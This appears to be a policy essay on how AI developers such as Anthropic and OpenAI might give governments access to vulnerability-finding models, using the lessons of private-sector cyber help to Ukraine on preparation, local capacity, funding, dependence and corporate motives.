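A developer that picks which states to help is making foreign policy, and a state it rejects has nowhere to appeal. Suppose two rival governments claim to run the same country and both ask for help in protecting its power stations. Anthropic could give access to one, both or neither, and each choice would affect who wins. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Mythos is moving between governments faster than regulators can agree* sums up how access is decided under Glasswing as "Anthropic decides". Governments could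 also press a developer to change its choices. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, by Louise Marie Hurel of the Royal United Services Institute, argues that this is easier when a company negotiates alone, without an industry standard behind it.

Hurel proposes that both sides publish their criteria. Under the June executive order, a classified threshold determines which models the US government sees first, so outsiders can't tell whether officials apply it fairly. She contrasts this with the EU's AI Act, which publicly specifies when the Commission may demand information about a general-purpose model or evaluate it. The contrast is fair, but the Act gives the Commission access as a regulator, to test whether a model is safe, and doesn't entitle ENISA to use the model to repair a hospital's software. According to IAPP, a Commission spokesman had said the EU would secure access to Mythos "if needed"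 once its enforcement powers began in August. When the EU got access, the Commission credited "constructive collaboration" with Anthropic.

Published criteria are the strongest of the three positions, partly because either a developer or a government could use them. Either could announce, for example, that a state qualifies if it has a working incident response team, reports flaws in shared software to the maintainers and lets the supplier check that it does. A state that fell short would know what to fix. The obvious objection is that standards take years to develop, while new models take only months. In reply, Hurel proposes starting with a shared vocabulary and a minimum of disclosure, and leaving the formal standards for later.

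Secrecy is a harder problem. A government may distrust a ministry because of an intercepted phone call that it can't reveal, and an accurate list of criteria would have to allow for such cases. The government could still publish the rule, keep the evidence secret, and let an independent reviewer with security clearance examine both. Britain had no such procedure in June, although its AI Security Institute had been testing Mythos since April.

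## What Ukraine teaches about preparation, local capacity, funding and dependence

A ministry can get the support of both an AI developer and the US government and still benefit little from a model, for example if the power companies it wants to protect have no staff free to install patches. Ukraine made good use of foreign help, and people who study the war cite early preparation, skilled staff and willing companies as reasons. How far an AI developer can rely on those lessons depends partly on how much the help achieved and how certain that effect is.

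### What explains Ukraine's resilience

Russia had launched around 800 cyber attacks on Ukraine by the end of March 2022, according to Beecroft, but they did less damage than many experts had expected. Ukrainian officials give much of the credit to foreign help. Their best example is Industroyer2, malware aimed at the electricity grid, which defenders stopped before it could do strategic harm.

*Cyber Security—Partnership between Defence, Society and Private Companies*, which Warren, Bartley and colleagues wrote for the Australian Army, gives more credit to Ukraine itself. It argues that the government, the army and civilian volunteers limited the damage, using defences Ukraine had built up over years of Russian attacks. The paper draws on 15 interviews and three workshops in the Baltic states. Many of the people consulted work in cyber defence or for friendly governments, so they may be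 inclined to credit the defenders. The paper also says foreign money, training and pressure for reform helped Ukraine build its defences, so its explanation overlaps with the officials'.

Other explanations start with Russia. In *Building the digital front line*, a study for the American think tank the Atlantic Council, Schroeder (2025) lists five factors that her colleague Justin Sherman identified. Only one is Ukraine's defensive strength. The others are Russia's trouble coordinating cyber attacks with the rest of the war, its limited resources, rivalry between its agencies, and its decision to prioritise other things. Beecroft describes a further split among scholars, with both groups playing down the defence, some because they think cyber attacks can't achieve much in a war and others because they think Russia got roughly what it wanted from them.

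The public record can't settle how much foreign help mattered. Suppose Russia attempts 100 serious attacks and five succeed. Perhaps Russia botches 20, Ukrainian teams stop 40 by themselves and foreign help stops 35. Or perhaps Russia botches 70, Ukrainian teams stop 20 and foreign help stops five. An outsider sees five successful attacks either way, but without foreign help, 40 would have succeeded in the first case and only ten in the second.

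Dozens of company representatives told Schroeder that they, too, found it hard to see whether their help had worked. Beecroft adds that no company had a complete picture of the Russian attacks, and that spying is especially easy to miss. A network may seem quiet because Russia prefers to spy on it rather than disrupt it.

The evidence from Ukraine is stronger for individual services than for the whole effort. If a missile destroys a data centre and a register survives because there is a copy abroad, the copy deserves the credit however poorly Russia's hackers were performing. An AI developer can therefore cite Ukraine to show that a specific kind of help worked, but the evidence that help from technology companies changed the course of the cyber war is much weaker.

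AI vulnerability discovery may also have been little help against most of the attacks Ukraine faced. Beecroft reported that by November 2022 Russia had gone back to DDoS attacks and phishing (tricking people into giving up a password or opening a malicious file), neither of which usually needs an unpatched flaw. Finding flaws might do more against a carefully prepared break-in at a power company, which Beecroft thought Russia could still be working on.

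### Preparation

Elon Musk switched on Starlink in Ukraine less than 12 hours after Mykhailo Fedorov, then the digital minister, asked him to on Twitter. SpaceX's president said the company had already been working with Ukraine for several weeks and was waiting for official approval, which it took the tweet to be. Fedorov's deputy gave a somewhat different account, saying the ministry had been unable to get a meeting with Musk before the invasion.

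Other companies also had ties to Ukraine before the invasion. In 2020 Microsoft signed an agreement with the digital ministry that included $500 million for two data centres, and Google opened its second research centre in the country. Fedorov toured Silicon Valley six months before the invasion. During the war's first month he signed over 4,000 appeals for help, some to companies that already knew him. Schroeder found that companies without such ties often struggled to work out which office to call, and that Ukrainian firms sometimes had to introduce them.

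Preparation helped because it moved slow steps out of the emergency. The same steps exist for AI access:

| Step | What happened in Ukraine | Equivalent for AI access |
|---|---|---|
| Legal permission | Parliament allowed government data in foreign clouds a week before the invasion | Permission to send source code and records of flaws to a foreign company's servers |
| Contacts | Fedorov met technology companies six months before the invasion | Verified accounts and a named person at the developer |
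| Purchasing | Four days into the invasion, the government let agencies skip normal procurement rules when necessary | Agreed prices and terms on data retention |
| Technical work | Amazon already had specialists in the country | A sealed test environment, and consent from the hospitals and power companies whose systems the state wants to test |

Ukraine was much better prepared in its relationships than in its contracts. NATO CCDCOE's *Ukraine's Cyber Defence Evolution* (2026), a brief from the NATO-accredited cyber defence centre in Estonia, notes that Ukraine acknowledged in its 2021 strategy that it had no effective model for working with private companies. Until 2025, its law on public-private partnerships didn't list cybersecurity. People coordinated quickly over Signal and WhatsApp with contacts they already trusted, but a channel could collapse when somebody changed jobs.

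The centre recommends that states sign standing agreements with technology companies in peacetime, with prices and delivery terms already settled. That is a sensible response to what went wrong in Ukraine, though Ukraine never tested it. The EU's Cyber Reserve may provide a closer test, because it lets member states call on private security firms under contracts signed in advance. Ukraine has begun the process of joining the reserve.

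Preparation matters even more for AI access. A traffic filter can start working in the middle of an attack, but finding a flaw, fixing it and distributing the repair can take weeks, so a state has to start long before anyone exploits the flaw. About 102 days passed between Anthropic's offer of Mythos and confirmation that ENISA was testing the model. A similar delay in wartime would leave many flaws open for an extra three months.

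Legal permission is easy to overlook. A state that still requires its data to stay in the country, as Ukraine did until February 2022, may be unable to use a hosted model on its most important systems.

The informal arrangements used in Ukraine are a bad model for early AI access. Russia would have gained very little if one of its officers had posed as a Ukrainian official on WhatsApp and asked Cloudflare to protect a website, but the same trick could give it access to a model that finds and exploits software flaws. A developer needs to know its contacts well enough to act quickly, but it still has to verify every account. Developers will also promise less in peacetime agreements than cloud storage providers would, because they replace their models every few months and the US government can block access regardless of the contract.

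### Local capacity

Before 2014, about 80% of Ukrainian government and private organisations ran network software that its maker had never supported or no longer supported. Much of this came from fraud, in which someone reported buying a real licence, bought a pirated or outdated copy and kept the difference. Senior officials estimated that by 2020 such software made up only 20% of the software on the country's networks. Schroeder credits anti-corruption work, including a public online system for government purchases.

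That change matters for AI because pirated and abandoned software often gets no patches. In 2014, a model could have found thousands of flaws in Ukrainian networks, but the owners would have had no patch to install for many of them. Corruption persisted into 2022, though, and Ukraine later dismissed two of its most senior cyber officials over the alleged embezzlement of $1.7 million through software purchases.

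Skilled people were just as important as clean purchasing. Russian jamming of GPS signals stopped substations from synchronising and threatened to cause blackouts. Working from abroad, Cisco staff developed a new industrial network switch that kept the grid manageable without GPS. An American official found room for the first batch on a cargo shipment to Poland, and a train took it into Ukraine. Engineers at Ukrenergo, the grid operator, then installed the switches, which required knowledge of the substations.

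Domestic capacity wasn't enough by itself. After years of foreign training, Ukraine still had known weaknesses, including its reliance on vulnerable local servers, and Beecroft concludes that training can't replace a rapid increase in outside help during an attack. Outside help also depended on good local coordination. Ukrainian agencies sent the same request to several companies, hoping one would answer, so some companies did work that nobody used.

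Old industrial systems are the hardest test of this lesson for AI. OpenAI says its programme will let utilities with fewer resources review legacy code and develop patches. Axios points out that many of these utilities also need more workers who understand the physical systems they protect. Restarting a 20-year-old pump controller at the wrong moment, for example, could cut off a town's water.

Suppose that a model reports 2,000 possible flaws at a regional power company, and that the company has five engineers who can each give 800 hours a year to the problem:

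1. Checking each finding takes two hours, or 4,000 hours in all.
2. Nine in ten turn out to be real, about the rate in Anthropic's open-source scan. That leaves 1,800.
3. Testing and installing a fix takes eight hours per flaw, or 14,400 hours.
4. The total is 18,400 hours. The engineers have 4,000 a year, so the job takes about four and a half years.

If a security firm uses the model to check and rank the findings, and the engineers deal only with the worst 100, the work needs 800 hours, which takes them about ten weeks. All these figures except the share of real flaws are assumptions, but they suggest that a struggling utility needs a short, reliable list far more than a complete one.

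Outside specialists can do much of the work of confirming reported vulnerabilities. The equipment's maker usually has to write the patch, but it may have closed or stopped supporting the product. Only the utility's own engineers can decide when to switch a machine off to install the patch. If there is no patch, they may have to disconnect the machine from the network or filter the traffic that reaches it. AI speeds up the checking and sometimes the patch writing, but it doesn't give the utility more engineers or a spare substation to use while equipment is off.

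Ukraine is better placed than most countries. InternetUA quotes Rafe Pilling of the security company Sophos, who described its cyber defence team as strong but overloaded. Such a team might do well to use a model first for sorting through logs, which saves work because the team has to handle about 16 incidents a day anyway. Using the model to scan code would add to the team's work, because someone has to fix every real flaw it finds.

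### Funding

Much of the help in 2022 was free, and companies soon warned that this couldn't last. Schroeder heard the same complaint across the United States and Europe: "we can't keep supporting Ukraine ourselves forever without government assistance." In October 2022 Musk announced that SpaceX would stop providing Starlink for free. The service continued, and by June 2023 the company had a Pentagon contract for it.

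The Cyber Defense Assistance Collaborative, a volunteer group of cybersecurity companies, had arranged $20–30 million worth of help for Ukraine by May 2024, but its work had slowed. This was partly because money was short and partly because many companies by then knew their Ukrainian partners and no longer needed an intermediary.

Governments then took over some of the cost. The Tallinn Mechanism, which 11 states set up in December 2023 to support Ukraine's civilian cyber defence, raised about $210 million in its first year. A separate coalition for the armed forces, led by Estonia and Luxembourg, had raised €1.1 billion in money and equipment by May 2025. Even so, several organisations in NATO CCDCOE's survey weren't sure their subsidised services would continue after the war. The centre warns that Ukraine may not be able to afford the commercial contracts that would replace them.

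Free help creates this problem when a recipient builds something permanent on it. A ministry that has moved its registers to a free cloud account still needs a cloud account when the offer ends, and by then it has little bargaining power as a customer.

A state can treat much of its AI use as a project. It can scan its code intensively for a few months, fix what it finds, and then run smaller scans when the code changes. Because the state keeps the repairs after the subsidy ends, a time limit does less harm than it would for a filter or a cloud account, provided the state can start promptly.

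OpenAI's target is for its subsidy to be used within six months of 3 September 2026. If that target applies to Ukraine, the ministry had 161 days to use the subsidy from the day its offer was announced. If it waited as long as ENISA did, it would have 59 days left. The ministry could find plenty of flaws in that time but would have to fix many of them later, at its own expense.

Donors could afford to keep a ministry's AI access going after a subsidy ends, if they wanted to. AISI's long simulated attacks cost about $85 for every 100 million tokens. At that price, a ministry would pay about $255,000 a month, or $3 million a year, for 300 billion tokens a month, which is the most that NATO's communications agency has used. The newest cyber models could easily cost more, but even at five times the price, the bill would be about 7% of what the Tallinn Mechanism raised in a year.

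The engineers who test and install patches at a power company are harder to fund, because subsidised tokens don't cover their salaries. OpenAI's commitment also includes training and technical support, which should help, but an understaffed utility will need to pay salaries long after the free access ends. The funding lesson from Ukraine therefore holds for AI, except that most of the lasting cost is for staff.

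### Dependence

Over 85% of the Ukrainian organisations that NATO CCDCOE surveyed rely heavily on American technology companies such as Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Cloudflare. The centre and its Ukrainian partners ran the survey and interviews between August and October 2025. They got answers from 39 people at 21 organisations, including government agencies, military bodies, private companies and civil society groups.

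"Over 85%" of the 21 organisations probably means 18. The centre says the sample is small and may not reflect Ukraine's whole cyber defence sector. It withholds the organisations' names for security reasons, which is understandable but prevents others from checking how typical they are. The interviews took place a few months after Washington suspended Ukraine's access to satellite images, so respondents may have been thinking about dependence on the United States. The percentage is therefore a rough guide, and the respondents' explanations of how dependence works are more useful.

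Their most common worry was lock-in, where a ministry builds its systems around one company's products in an emergency and later finds that leaving would mean rebuilding nearly everything. Ukraine's government adopted rules in 2024 to prevent this in state systems. The centre's other example is Starlink, whose owner could decide how far Ukrainian operations reached. In September 2022, Musk refused to extend coverage for the attack on the Russian fleet. He did so before his announcement about money, so the funding dispute can't explain the refusal, although the centre's brief puts the two events in the opposite order.

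Most respondents still thought the dependence was worth it. In Kherson, Russian forces had seized local data centres and network equipment, so keeping everything in Ukraine was not a safe alternative. One official said the risk of losing data in the fighting "far outweighs" the risk of storing it abroad. The centre recommends that allies negotiate jointly with the big providers and invest in alternatives, but it doesn't suggest that Ukraine should have refused the help.

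Technical lock-in should be weaker for AI access. A ministry can give the same source code to another developer's model, and a patch works whichever model helped write it. Staff would have to adapt their tools and learn how the new model behaves, but they wouldn't have to move a population register. Ukraine also has some choice of developer. Jamie MacColl of the Royal United Services Institute told the BBC that Ukraine already had AI tools from OpenAI's competitors, including Google.

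Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are all American, so having three suppliers wouldn't protect Ukraine from a US government order covering all of them. Such an order could coincide with one affecting cloud services or satellite images. Adding an American AI model to a defence that already relies on American products makes Ukraine more dependent on US government decisions.

An open-weight model would partly protect against an American order, although the best ones are Chinese and less capable than the leading American models. A ministry would also want to check such a model very carefully before giving it access to the power grid's code. But it might be good enough as a backup for reading logs or finishing half-written patches.

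People can become dependent too. According to Johnson, Kushneruk said at the announcement in New York that the aim was to make human defenders faster. Losing the model would slow down defenders who had stayed in practice, but if the ministry stops training people to read logs because the model does it well, a withdrawal could leave it worse off than before the offer. The ministry could test for this by switching the model off for a week and checking whether the team can still handle 16 incidents a day.

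### Why companies helped, and whether they would again

Schroeder studied companies' motives through confidential interviews with executives and roundtables with companies, governments and civil society. She found that companies helped mainly because of the moral clarity of the war and because helping fit well with their business. The difficulty of coordinating help and the fear of Russian retaliation held them back.

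Nearly every executive mentioned moral clarity, and one called Ukraine "the easiest of all scenarios I could imagine". Their customers mostly agreed. In a Monmouth University poll in March 2022, 89% of Americans said Russia's actions were unjustified. Moral clarity also mattered inside the companies, because only a small number of employees had the necessary skills and many people in the industry dislike working for a military. It overcame that reluctance, at least for a while.

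Companies also had much to gain. One executive said that close access to Russian hacking methods was "a gold mine" for firms that sell threat intelligence. Others found that governments were more willing to buy products that had worked in Ukraine. Fedorov encouraged this competition. Between March 2022 and July 2024, he publicly asked named companies for help 52 times, thanked those that gave it and criticised firms whose business he thought harmed Ukraine.

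Executives have an obvious reason to talk about principles first, although confidentiality seems to have made some of them frank about profit. A bigger weakness of Schroeder's interviews is that the executives came from companies active in Ukraine. Firms that stayed away might have given different reasons for their decisions, and a state hoping for help in the next war would want to know them.

Fear of retaliation mostly discouraged work that needed people or equipment in Ukraine. It mattered less for services run from abroad, partly because Russian hackers were already attacking the big companies. "We were already targeted on a daily basis," one executive said. An AI developer offering hosted access is in a similar position, because it doesn't have to send anyone to Ukraine and its models are valuable enough to attract Russian hackers whether or not it helps the country.

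Moral clarity is the motive least likely to recur. If two countries fought over a border and each had a believable story about who started it, customers and employees would disagree, and public appeals like Fedorov's would persuade fewer people. Companies would still have a business interest in helping, but it would favour whichever side was the better customer. Microsoft's partial break with the Israeli military shows how unstable a company's position can become when a war divides its customers and employees.

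AI developers might find it easier than the companies of 2022 to help without strong feelings, because opening a hosted account takes less of their employees' time than moving a country's registers abroad. But one of their business motives, learning about Russian attacks from Ukrainian requests, conflicts with protecting the recipient well. A developer can learn from the requests only if it can read them, so a ministry that insists on zero data retention is a less valuable partner.

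Even when the moral case is clear, companies may not help a country under attack if the attacker is an important market. Schroeder cites a 2024 study of Ukraine's lessons for Taiwan by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which identified 18 American technology companies that had helped Ukraine on the battlefield or kept essential services running. None had significant economic or financial ties to Russia. Most Americans might well see a Chinese invasion of Taiwan as they saw Russia's invasion of Ukraine, but American technology companies do far more business in China than they ever did in Russia. An AI developer with few Chinese customers would risk less by helping Taiwan than a company that makes its hardware in China.
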